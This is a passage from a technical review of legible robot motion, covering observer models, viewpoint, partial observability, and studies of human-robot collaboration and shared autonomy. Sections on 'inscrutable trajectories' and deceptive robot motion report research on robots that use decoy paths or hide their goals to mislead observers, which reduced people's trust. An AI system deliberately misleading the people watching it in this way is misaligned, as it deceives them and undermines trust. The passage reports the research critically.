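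In the worked example, omitting a third bottle at (6, 10) made the bend misleading. Omitting an object farther away, at (8, 10), has the same effect if the observer initially considers all three goals equally likely. The figures in this table are also illustrations, not findings.

| | Robot's model, bent path at (2, 2) | Observer, bent path at (2, 2) | Observer, straight path at (0.6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
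| True goal | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Other bottle | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Object at (8, 10) | not included | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The bend makes the left bottle very unlikely, as the robot planned. But (2, 2) lies almost exactly on the straight line from the start to the object at (8, 10), so the observer now considers that object the most likely goal.

A cap on C would hardly help here, because the bent path is barely longer than the straight one and most caps would allow it. To keep the omitted object from overtaking the true goal at this height, the cap would have to limit the extra length to about half a percent, which would rule out nearly all exaggeration. The unknown model doesn't help much either, getting a probability of only 0.06 at (2, 2) in the previous table, because the motion is still a reasonable way to reach the target. Both remedies guard against strange motion, but this motion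 looks normal to someone who expects the robot to reach for the third object.

The robot therefore needs the right list of candidate goals. If its model included the third object, it would find that no point at this height gives the true goal a probability above about 0.40, and it would go almost straight. This would avoid the misleading exaggeration, but the robot's goal would remain ambiguous.

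One could add every object within reach to the list, but a legible path can achieve less as the number of candidates grows, and Dragan notes that in complex scenes it has little advantage over a predictable one. She suggests that a robot with several objects to collect could use the legibility score to choose the order in which it takes them. In the example, it might remove the object on the far right first, so that a bend towards the right bottle would no longer point to anything else.

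The list of possible goals also depends on what the observer thinks the robot can do. Someone who believes a robot can't lift a heavy pot will not suspect it of reaching for one. Dragan and Srinivasa propose to represent such beliefs through the prior probabilities of the goals. The robot would then have to learn what each person believes about its abilities, and these beliefs may differ as widely as people's expectations of HERB did.

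### Choosing the cap for a new scene or person

The value of 40 from the experiment has no meaning in another scene, because β is measured in the units of C. If the same motion were twice as large and took the same time, its squared speed would be four times as high. A designer could set the cap as a percentage above the straight path's value of C, but scenes also differ in how much exaggeration they need. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning β from the individual user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is, which the robot can measure using the legibility score of the predictable path.

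Ambiguous scenes are often crowded, and in a crowded scene the observer is more likely to have in mind an object missing from the robot's list of goals. A rule that relaxes the cap in ambiguous scenes would therefore make the robot exaggerate most where an incomplete list does the most damage.

Extra cost may also be a poor measure of surprise. Sreedharan and colleagues compare two situations in which the same behaviour is equally far from the best available plan. They argue that it is more surprising in the one where the agent had many better options, because the agent ignored all of them. If they are right, a path with a cost 10 percent above the minimum could seem normal on a cluttered table and odd on an empty one, so even a percentage cap would not carry over from one table to the other.

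The cap also depends on the robot's version of C. Someone who expects a robot to turn one joint at a time may be surprised by a smooth, direct reach, even though its cost under the model is low and it lies well inside the trust region. Expectations can also change as a person watches the robot work. Dragan points out that this changes C and therefore the legibility score, so a cap chosen on the first day may be wrong a week later.

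More recent planners make the degree of exaggeration easier to adjust. According to *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), most earlier methods produced only a single, maximally legible path. The paper presents a planner that takes the desired legibility score as an input and generates more ambiguous motion when the score is low. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a controller, trained on recorded demonstrations, that moves the robot legibly in ambiguous scenes and efficiently in others. Neither adjustment helps if the score or the measure of ambiguity covers only the goals on the robot's list. If the list contains two bottles but the observer has a third object in mind, requesting a higher score would send the hand farther to the right.

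## Observers who see only part of the motion

An observer who shares the robot's expected cost function and its list of candidate goals can still miss its signal if she sits in the wrong place or something blocks her view. The worked example treated the table as a flat plan, as seen from directly above. For an observer looking from there, the bend through (2, 2) raises the probability of the right bottle to 0.80.

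### A bend that disappears from the side

Suppose the observer sits at the right-hand end of the table, her eyes level with the robot's hand, and looks along the line of the bottles. She can see how far forward and how high the hand is, but not how far left or right. The right bottle hides the left one, and the points (0.6, 2) and (2, 2) look the same to her.

If she moves her chair slightly towards the robot, so that she looks across the line of the bottles at an angle of 20 degrees, she sees the bottles as separate. Ignoring perspective, the left bottle now appears 8.4 units from the hand's starting point and the right one 10.4, both in the same direction. The hand seems to move along a line through both bottles, so its approach doesn't look like a detour for either. With C as path length in her view, both bottles keep a probability of 0.50 until the hand passes the left one. By then it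 has covered about four fifths of its path, whether that path is straight or bent.

She could see a different signal, the hand rising as it moves forward. If the hand is 2 units higher when it draws level with the left bottle, the probability that the right bottle is the goal is 0.77. Someone looking straight down would not see the rise.

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa let the robot find such signals itself in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016). Dragan explains in her thesis that the robot projects its path onto the observer's image plane, as a camera at the observer's position would record it, and computes C from the projection. In her example, a sideways swing works well for an observer across the table but not for one beside the robot. For the observer beside it, the planner finds a path with the same cost that bends in another direction.

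The thesis also covers observers who temporarily lose sight of the hand, for example when it passes behind a box. The observer model treats the hidden part of the motion like the future part, and accounts for everything the robot could be doing there. Exaggerating the motion behind the box doesn't make the goal clearer, so the robot exaggerates only the visible parts, and can exaggerate them more without exceeding the cap on C.

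Dragan uses pictures to illustrate how a wrong viewpoint affects a reach, but does not measure the effect in people. She did measure an effect of viewpoint for pointing gestures. Eighty people each saw one image, taken from the robot's left or right, of the robot pointing at one of two objects. They then named the object and rated their confidence. Some images showed an efficient pose and others a pose planned to rule out the other object. She counted the confidence rating as negative when the answer was wrong.

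Average confidence differed between the two viewpoints by 3.85 points for the efficient pose but by only 0.25 for the legible pose. Changing the viewpoint therefore affected confidence much less for the legible pose, even though the robot had not planned either pose for a particular viewpoint. The statistics for this contrast are unclear because the thesis reports an F-value of 64.8 with a p-value of .057, which cannot both be right. The result also may not carry over to reaching, where a bend can disappear completely from view, as in the example above.

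### Restaurant robots and the customer's field of view

A robot carrying food to a table has to show several customers whether it is coming to them, some of whom are looking elsewhere. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni addressed this problem in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022) by using each person's position and orientation to work out what they can see. In *Legibot* (2024), Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani built on that work with a planner that updates the robot's path as it drives.

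The planner first predicts the path an observer would expect for each candidate goal. It then rewards the robot for moving in the same direction as the expected path to its true goal, and penalises it for moving in the same direction as the others. It adds up this similarity point by point:

similarity = Σ v · h · cos(angle between actual and expected direction)

The factor v is 1 if the point lies within the observer's field of view and 0 otherwise, so points she cannot see add nothing to the sum. The factor h gives more weight to points where the robot is far from its true goal compared with the other goals. A separate cost, adapted from Taylor and colleagues, encourages the robot to stay where she can see it.

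Amirian and colleagues tested the planner with 132 people recruited online. The videos showed a simulated Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, from the seat of one of two customers. After each of three segments, which together covered the first three quarters of the path, participants said which customer the robot was approaching. The legible path did better in the first two segments (p < .0001 for both) but not in the third (p = .53). An overall score from 0 to 1 gave more weight to early correct answers. Its confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible path and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one.

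The robot estimates where a customer's head is pointing and assumes that she sees 120 degrees, which allows for some head movement. The experiment did not test what happens when this assumption is wrong. If she sees less, the robot may make its clearest motion where she can't see it. If she sees more, she also sees parts of the motion that the score left out, so the robot may seem to be heading for another table during those parts.

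Amirian and colleagues mention a restaurant study in which paths personalised for one customer helped that customer infer the robot's goal but could make it harder for others to do so. The reference number they give is for an unrelated paper, but the description fits the study by Taylor and colleagues.

### Several observers with different views

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, published in February 2026, puts several observers into one planning problem. Each can see only a fixed region of the plane, and these regions may overlap. Each also has a motive M between −1 and 1. The robot should inform observers with a positive motive and keep its goal from those with a negative one. It looks for the path with the highest value of

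Σ M · Legibility(visible part) + Σ |M| · (1 − Legibility(visible part))

where the first sum covers the friendly observers and the second the hostile ones. The legibility score is the usual one, with squared speed as the basis of C, but the planner computes it separately for each observer from the stretches inside her region.

The worked example shows how one path can inform one observer and not another. Suppose a friend sees the table only up to 2 units from the robot, and a rival sees only the part between 4 and 8 units. The hand moves to (2, 2), returns to the middle at (0, 4), goes straight ahead to (0, 8) and only then turns to the right bottle. When the hand leaves the friend's view, she gives the right bottle a probability of 0.80. The rival sees the hand travel exactly between the bottles, so the rival's probability stays at 0.50. The detour makes the path 27 percent longer.

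The plan fails if the friend can see farther than the robot assumed, as far as the rival's region. The posterior depends only on where the hand is now, so her probability drops back to 0.50 when the hand returns to the middle, and she ends up knowing less than if she had seen only what the robot expected.

The planner, called DUBIOUS, starts with a straight line of 40 points. In each of 1,000 rounds, it generates 100 random variations of the path and shifts the path towards the better ones. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, it does not follow the gradient, because the score changes abruptly at the edge of a region. It also has no cap on C, and the paths become more extreme the longer it runs.

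If the observer is hostile, the planner can make a decoy goal look probable while she is watching, or it can penalize paths through the region she can see so that the robot goes around it.

In the simplest test, one friendly observer sees only part of the plane. The straight path, which doesn't try to signal the goal, has a legibility score of 0.440 for her. A path planned for an observer who sees everything scores 0.333, which is 0.107 lower, because most of its exaggeration takes the robot out of her view. The path that DUBIOUS plans for her region scores 0.452, only 0.012 more than the straight path. The gain is small in this layout because the path that keeps the robot in her region longest also leads towards the wrong goals.

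The next table shows three layouts with one friendly and one hostile observer. The last column gives the objective's value for these scores.

| Layout | Path | Legibility, friendly | Legibility, hostile | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions overlap, equal weights | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 | 1.00 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 | 1.25 |
| | Around the hostile region | 0.540 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Friendly region (weight 1) inside hostile region (weight 0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.57 |
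| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.54 |
| Hostile region (weight 1) inside friendly region (weight 0.25) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.68 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.72 |

In the first layout, the robot can signal its goal to the friendly observer in the part of her region that the hostile observer does not see. If one region lies inside the other, the robot has little room to do this, and the two scores fall together. In the second layout, the path from DUBIOUS is worse than a straight line even by the paper's own objective. One likely reason is that the planner optimises something slightly different, rewarding a high probability for the decoy instead of a low probability for the true goal.

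The path around the hostile region gets a zero because the planner, by convention, sets an observer's probability for the true goal to zero when she sees nothing. A real observer would still have her initial guess, which would give the true goal a probability of 0.33 with three equally likely goals. This is slightly more than the 0.294 she reaches with the decoy path, so avoiding her might not be the better strategy.

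No people took part in these tests, and the scores come from the same observer model that DUBIOUS uses to plan. The planner also has an exact description of every region, and the regions never move. The paper leaves for future work observers with uncertain or changing regions, and better models of human observers.

### The same objective with its sign reversed

Planning against a hostile observer is a form of deceptive motion, which Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). When there are two candidate goals, a robot that minimises its legibility score makes the wrong goal seem as probable as possible to the observer throughout the motion. In the worked example, it would swing to the left before reaching for the right bottle. Dragan compares this strategy with two others: switching back and forth between the goals, and keeping both equally probable.

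In an online study, 313 people watched a disc move across a screen until the video stopped at one of six moments. They then named the disc's goal and rated their confidence. As the observer model predicted, exaggerating towards the wrong goal deceived people most. Keeping the goals equally probable came second. Exaggerating also worked when 120 people judged videos of HERB's arm. When the hand finally turned to the other bottle, some viewers explained this away, for example as the robot "trying to get the correct angle".

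People do not always recognise such motion as deceptive. Twelve people played a game where they had to guess which bottle HERB would take and grab it first. Seven thought the robot had deceived them on purpose, while five attributed the misleading motion to the programmer or to the way the arm works. Trust in the robot fell on average. These experiments did not vary the viewpoint, but someone at the end of the table would be unable to see a bend meant to mislead, just as they cannot see one meant to reveal the goal.

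### Actions that look alike

Some robots communicate through a sequence of separate actions instead of a continuous path. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes controlled observability planning, a framework for planning such sequences that Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in 2019. Every action produces an observation, but different actions can produce the same one.

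The observer keeps a list of all the states the world could be in. When an observation arrives, she considers every action the robot could perform in each listed state and keeps the resulting states that fit the observation. A plan is j-legible if the final list is compatible with at most j candidate goals. With j = 1, only the true goal remains. This version uses no probabilities. It also doesn't reward revealing the goal early, because the observer receives the observations only after the robot has finished.

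Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that loads crates at a port, with a supervisor who knows which crates are there at the start. Her sensors detect when the robot loads a crate or receives new cargo, but not which crates are involved. If the robot loads the red crate first, she can identify it from what remains. If new cargo arrives first, she no longer knows what the port contains, so she cannot tell which crate went onto the ship. Both plans use the same actions and have the same result for the port, but only the plan that loads the red crate first is legible.

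A small grid shows how the best plan depends on what the sensors reveal. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a three-by-three grid. Its goal is the top right corner, and the other candidate is the top left. The shortest plans to its goal take one step right and two steps up, in any order. The observer does not see the robot, but she learns of each step from a sensor. If the robot steps right, reaching the left corner would take two more steps than the shortest route there. Once she knows of that step, the right corner has a probability of 0.88, with C as the number of steps.

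Now suppose the sensor in the bottom row reports a sideways step but not its direction. The table shows the probability of the true goal after each of the three steps.

| Plan | All steps reported in full | Direction missing in the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Right, up, up | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Up, right, up | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 |
| Up, up, right | 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 |

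When the observer gets full reports, the robot should step right at once. If the reports leave out the direction, this becomes the worst plan, and the robot should go up first and then right. In terms of controlled observability, stepping right at once then leaves both goals possible, while each of the other two plans leaves only one.

Wrongly trusting the bottom sensor is the worse mistake here. A robot that does so steps right first and gives the observer no information, while one that wrongly distrusts the sensor goes up first and delays the information by only one step. Caution can do more harm than this, as it did in the earlier example, where the friend lost information because she saw more than the robot assumed. Nothing in the framework prevents either mistake, because the observer is assumed to know how the robot plans and which actions produce which observations. The chapter on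 legibility in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* contains no test with people.

### Putting the observer's belief into the plan

Lists of possible states treat likely and unlikely explanations alike. Miura and Zilberstein added probabilities in 2021 with the observer-aware Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models an agent that chooses a series of actions, with uncertain results and a reward at each step. In the observer-aware version, the reward depends on what the observer believes. For legible behaviour, the reward rises as the observer becomes more certain of the true goal. The robot works out the observer's belief by inverse planning, as in the observer model for motion, but the observer in this model sees every state and action.

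Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, removed this last assumption. Their observer updates her belief about the state s of the world, which includes the robot's goal, as follows:

new belief(s′) ∝ Σₐ P(observation | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s) · belief(s)

The observer starts with her previous belief and predicts which actions a roughly rational robot would take in each state. She then works out which states those actions would lead to and gives more weight to the ones that fit her new observation. Seeing nothing also counts as an observation, because it lowers the probability of states in which she would have seen the robot.

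One simulated maze has three candidate goals, and the observer can see only one row of cells. If the goal is on the left, the robot enters the visible row at the far left instead of taking the nearest way in, then steps out of sight and back several times before going on to the goal. Each reappearance makes the modeled observer more certain of the goal. A person might think the robot had broken down, a possibility this observer model leaves out.

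Lepers and colleagues also planned for an observer who considers this possibility, which they represented as random behaviour. They had the robot move so that random behaviour would seem as improbable as possible. In the same maze, the robot drives straight through the middle of the visible row. This path looks normal for all three goals, but it does not help the observer tell them apart.

How reliably the observer notices the robot also affects the route. In another maze, if the observer always sees the robot when it is in a visible cell, the robot takes the short route to the goal. If she sees it only half the time, it takes a longer route with more visible cells. A robot with the wrong estimate of how often she sees it would choose the wrong route, but Lepers and colleagues did not calculate how much worse that route would be or test their plans on people. Their robot also knows at every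 step what the observer has just seen. This is easy to know if a cell is always either visible or hidden, but difficult if a person may fail to notice the robot.

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, showed how to get legible plans without building a special planner. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The robot then translates each plan into what the observer would perceive and estimates how probable she would find each candidate goal. To do this, it compares the shortest plan for that goal with the shortest plan that also contains the actions she has observed. It then picks the plan with the best legibility after a deduction for length.

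The translation can represent many kinds of limited view. Persiani and Hellström tested it by randomly removing 0 to 80 percent of the actions and their details from what the observer receives. For four of their nine planning problems, the next table shows the ratio of the best plan's legibility to the shortest plan's, with no deduction for length.

| Share removed | Logistics | Blocks world | Kitchen | Intrusion detection |
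|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.08 | 2.44 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.70 | 3.03 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 1.53 | 2.91 | 1.51 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.16 |

In logistics problems, the advantage of a legible plan almost disappears as the observer sees less of it. In intrusion detection problems, a legible plan has an advantage only when the observer misses part of it. Persiani and Hellström suspect that missing observations do less harm when a problem has actions that serve only one goal, because seeing even a few of those actions identifies the goal. They conclude that the effect of missing observations is hard to predict for a new problem.

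Legible plans could also be long. In the blocks world, where a robot stacks blocks, they took about six times as many steps as the shortest plan, partly because the robot could repeat a loop of actions that indicated its goal. A strong penalty for length prevented this, but it also removed almost all of the gain in legibility.

In all these tests the robot knew how much the observer would miss, though not which actions a real person would overlook. The figures therefore don't show how well a plan made for a fully informed observer would work for one who misses 40 percent of the actions. Persiani and Hellström leave studies with people to future work, but they describe a rescue robot whose human commander follows it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot drives over obstacles to keep away from the other rooms it might be searching, because the route looks clear on the commander's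 map. If the map showed the obstacles, the commander would see the robot taking a difficult route for no obvious reason.

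## Working beside the robot: people who act on what they infer

The people in the online video studies were passive observers, because nothing they did next depended on the goal they named. A person working beside a robot, or a pedestrian deciding on which side to pass one, is an acting observer, because she chooses her actions based on what she infers. An acting observer has to judge when she is sure enough to begin, and a mistake wastes her time or effort. The robot may also respond to what she does, or learn from it.

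### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps observers who have to act on what they infer. Eighteen people, only five of whom had a technical background, worked with a two-armed robot to fill tea orders. The robot fetched a cup in one of four colours, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour from matching bins, so they had to know which cup the robot was reaching for before they could start.

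Each round consisted of four orders. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups were far apart, but the back cups were closer together, so the third order was ambiguous and was the main test of the planners.

Each participant completed one round with predictable motion, one with legible motion and one with functional motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. Because the functional planner searches at random, the researchers generated a few paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score, thereby testing functional motion at its most misleading.

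All reaches to a given cup took the same time. The robot moved predictably in a practice round, so people had already seen that kind of motion when the test began.

The main measure was coordination time, from the start of the robot's motion until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Total task time ran until the last ingredient touched the tray. People also rated the collaboration for qualities such as fluency, trust and safety, and said which of the three robot "programs" was fastest, easiest and best.

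### Faster coordination, but a smaller gain overall

On the ambiguous order, coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

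The advantage in total task time was smaller, and Dragan and colleagues did not find it significant (p = .27). Videos showed that some people inferred the right cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which slowed them down. But 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, and a sign test on that count gives a p-value of about .008. The published test seems to ignore that everyone worked with all three planners, since it has 51 degrees of freedom, as if each of the 54 trials came from a different person. The evidence for a small time saving is therefore probably stronger than the published p-value suggests.

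The researchers conclude that legible motion makes collaboration more fluent than predictable motion, but participants' ratings support this only weakly. Functional motion scored significantly lower than the other two on every scale, but legible motion scored only slightly higher than predictable motion, with no significant difference on any scale. Participants showed a clearer preference when they compared the programs directly. They favoured the legible program when they had to choose the fastest, easiest and best (p < .01), and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall.

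Functional motion harmed coordination but did not frighten people as much as the researchers had expected. Most people kept working while the arm moved, and they complained about having to guess which cup the robot was reaching for rather than about safety. Several saw a purpose in the random detours. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said the robot "tricked me".

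People also rated the legible motion as slightly more predictable than the predictable one, and their ratings of the two qualities were strongly correlated (r = .91). In the online follow-up with 16 people, who did not have to infer a goal, most choices had favoured the straight reach. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people who need to infer a goal come to see the motion that helps them as the one they would have expected. If so, a robot should not learn its expected cost function from ratings people give after working with it, because those ratings partly measure how useful the motion was.

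### What an early cue is worth

A person collecting ingredients can work while the robot is still reaching, so every second by which she infers the goal sooner is a second she can use. But she also has to weigh the risk of starting on the wrong order. Suppose that a correct start gains her an amount g compared with waiting, and a wrong start costs her an amount c. Starting is worthwhile if

P(goal) · g > (1 − P(goal)) · c, or P(goal) > c ÷ (c + g)

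If a wrong start loses four times as much as a correct start gains, she should begin once the probability of one goal exceeds 0.80. In the worked example with two bottles, the probability reaches 0.80 about a quarter of the way through the motion on the bent path, and nearly halfway through on the straight path. For a reach that takes ten seconds, she can therefore start about two seconds earlier with the bent path. This simplified rule ignores what she would learn by waiting a little longer, but it shows why the same motion can be clear enough for one task and not for another.

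In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), 24 people in virtual reality used a handheld tool to take a peg from a robot arm. The experiment varied how early in the movement they could see the angle at which they would have to pick up the peg, and they performed better when they could see it earlier. This supports giving people information early, though the experiment tested the angle of an object, not a choice between goals.

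An early cue helps much less if the person's task does not depend on the robot's goal. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people without robot experience to screw nuts onto bolts while an arm removed blocks from the same table. A screen showed them which bolt came next, so they could work without knowing which block the arm was reaching for. Legible motion made no significant difference to their comfort (p = .57), but they were much more comfortable when the arm stayed out of their part of the table (p = .0001). Howell and colleagues did not measure how quickly people inferred the arm's goal, so legible motion may have helped in ways that comfort ratings don't capture.

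### Correcting a robot that makes mistakes

Legible motion might also help a supervisor see early where a robot is heading and stop it before it makes a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 blocks into holes of the matching colour, and could push the arm elsewhere at any time. The researchers told people that the robot was learning from these corrections and that successful placements would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

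The competent robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of trials and the weak robot in 25 percent. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and half missed the holes. Each robot's motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible, which gave six groups of ten people. The table shows when people in four of these groups made their first correction.

| | Competent robot | Weak robot |
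|---|---|---|
| Time until correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Time until correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Path still to travel, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |
| Path still to travel, legible motion | 16% | 4% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the weak one. The researchers suspect that people expected more of it and stepped in at the first sign of trouble. However, the researchers found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections or helped people judge whether a correction was necessary. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

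Legibility may have made so little difference because most people waited until the robot had almost arrived, when any path shows where it is going. They had less reason to hurry than in the tea task, since the bonus depended on successful placements and not on speed. Exaggerating the motion towards one of four holes also can't warn a supervisor that the robot will narrowly miss the correct hole.

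The study's other main finding is doubtful. The researchers report that people overlooked 11 percent of the weak robot's planned failures but only 3 percent of the competent robot's, and needlessly corrected 2 percent of the weak robot's planned successes. The weak robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes, so these rates imply about 1,290 corrections, but the researchers counted 1,411. The numbers fit if somebody swapped the labels and 11 percent is really the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. People would then have overlooked 4 percent of the weak robot's failures and 7 percent of the competent robot's, the reverse of the published finding. Legibility had no significant effect on any of these rates, so that result would stand.

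In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied what makes a person intervene, using corrections from 120 people on the same task. Learning algorithms often assume that people become more likely to correct a robot as its path becomes less efficient. A model using seven features of the motion predicted corrections better than one using efficiency alone. Removing features such as efficiency or how directly the arm was heading for the goal made the predictions worse, but Wang and colleagues report no such drop for legibility.

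Wang and colleagues also reversed the roles and had the robot infer where the person wanted to move the arm. Combining the time of a correction with the position and direction of the first push gave a better estimate than either source alone, but only when they left out corrections in the last tenth of the path. When they included these, position and direction alone did better. Corrections before 70 percent of the path made up only 6.5 percent of the data, too few for them to analyse separately.

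### Showing the user what the robot believes

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers which object she wants and helps her reach it. The robot has no goal of its own. The user knows the goal but cannot see whether the robot has inferred it correctly. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards the tissue looks like help towards the cup, so she keeps steering even when she could let go. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the robot's help show which object it has inferred she wants.

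The robot updates its belief with each joystick input, according to how probable that input would be if the user wanted each object. It then considers possible actions a and scores how clearly each one indicates G*, the object it thinks most likely:

L(a) = log P(a | G*) − log P(a | closest rival)

P(a | G) is the probability that a user who wanted object G would steer with action a, and the closest rival is the other object for which a is most probable. The robot chooses the action that maximises w · L(a) minus the remaining distance to G*, where the weight w sets how much legibility matters. The calculation covers only one step rather than a whole path, so the robot can repeat it as the user steers.

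The resulting motion is a weighted average of the user's input and the robot's action. The user's share is 60 percent when the robot is unsure or far from the object, and falls to as little as 20 percent as the robot becomes confident and gets close. If the user releases the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two objects close together. The system paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred. They rated the robot after separate trials.

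| | w = 0 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the object it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people did little better than guessing between the two objects. The medium weight gave them almost all the benefit, and some found the robot too assertive at the highest weight. The first row shows how many people felt understood, whether or not the robot had inferred the right object.

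Fifteen people, some of whom may have taken part earlier, used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible help, they steered 27 percent less and rated the robot's behaviour more intuitive (8.25 instead of 5.08). The task took 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9) because the robot left the shortest path to make its belief clear.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) presented a related idea, in which the robot's help shows the user how it interprets her joystick movements so she can learn to give clearer input.

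### Acting on the wrong goal

None of these experiments deliberately gave the robot a wrong observer model and measured what people did as a result. Even the tea study does not show how often misleading motion made people start on the wrong ingredients, because coordination time ran until they had found the right cup. We therefore have to work out from the formalism how much worse people who act on their inferences would do if the robot's model of them were wrong.

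An error in the robot's model of a person delays her if she is cautious and can lead her to make a mistake she has to undo if she is hasty. Consider the person who also has a third bottle in mind, at (6, 10), and suppose mistakes matter little enough that she starts once one goal reaches a probability of 0.50. The robot's bend through (2, 2) raises the third bottle to 0.53, so she starts on the wrong task. If the robot had reached straight for its target, she would have started on the right one about halfway through the reach. If she needs a probability of 0.80, the bend only makes her wait.

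In shared autonomy, the robot uses the same model of the user to infer what she wants and to predict how she will read its motion, so one error in the model can distort both. The robot may choose the wrong object and signal that choice in a way she misreads as agreement. If she then lets go of the joystick, the robot takes full control. If she notices and resists when the robot is 90 percent confident and close to the object, her input contributes only 30 percent of the motion until it changes the robot's belief. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong inferences, and they acknowledge that legible, assertive help could make such errors harder to ignore.

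A robot that learns from people can also learn the wrong thing when they misread its motion. If a supervisor mistakes a motion towards the wrong hole for one towards the right hole, she will not intervene, and the robot may treat that as approval. If a wide bend towards the right hole looks like a mistake to her, she may push the arm away and teach the robot to avoid a correct placement. The robot in the correction study did not learn, so the study did not test either outcome.

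*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) did measure false lessons, though they had a different cause. The robot could not represent some of the things people wanted to correct. For instance, a person might push the arm to keep it away from her body, and lower it in the process. A robot that considers only the arm's height above the table will infer that she wants it lower.

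Their remedy compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have produced the same change in height. If a much smaller push would have been enough, the person probably meant something else, and the robot learns less from the correction. In a study with 12 people, this brought the robot's behaviour closer to what participants wanted when the robot could not represent the reason for a correction (p = .001), and made no significant difference when it could. A similar check might help a robot with a wrong observer model, but only for corrections that look inefficient. A supervisor who misreads the robot's goal may push the arm efficiently towards the place she thinks is right, or may see no mistake and not push at all.

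## Passing in a hallway: the wrong kind of intent and a distracted pedestrian

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway has to act on what she infers from its motion, just as the people who filled tea orders beside a robot had to infer which cup it would take. She can usually tell where the robot is going, because the hallway has only two ends and it is coming towards her, but she can't tell on which side it will pass. If the robot's model includes only destinations as candidate goals, its motion will signal something she already knows.

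Goyal and colleagues examined this problem in two studies. The first compared robots that signal a destination with robots that signal a passing side. The second tested whether signalling still helps distracted people.

### Five ways to drive down a hallway

The researchers built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers in their laboratory. Forty-five people pretended to be factory workers on an inspection round, walking the hallway and putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end. A Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot, drove the other way, so people met it head-on at every crossing. People set off when a gong sounded. Each person made six crossings with each of five controllers, in an order that varied between people.

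The robot drove at no more than 0.33 metres per second, while people walked at about 1.1. At these speeds, the robot and a person would meet within about four seconds even if they started at opposite ends of the hallway. A signal that takes two seconds to become clear uses up half of the encounter.

Twenty times a second, the robot evaluated 250 possible motions for the next three seconds, assuming that the person would keep walking at her current velocity. All five controllers took account of safety and progress, but they differed in what they rewarded beyond that:

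- The destination controller used the two ends of the hallway as candidate goals and rewarded motion that made the robot's own end more probable.
- The fixed-side controller used points to the left and right of the robot's endpoint as candidate goals. The researchers assigned the side at random beforehand, and the robot kept to it throughout an encounter.
- The adaptive-side controller used the same two points, but inferred from the person's path which side she was likely to take, and signalled the other.
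- Social Momentum rewarded motion that reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging.
- The last controller had no reward for revealing intent.

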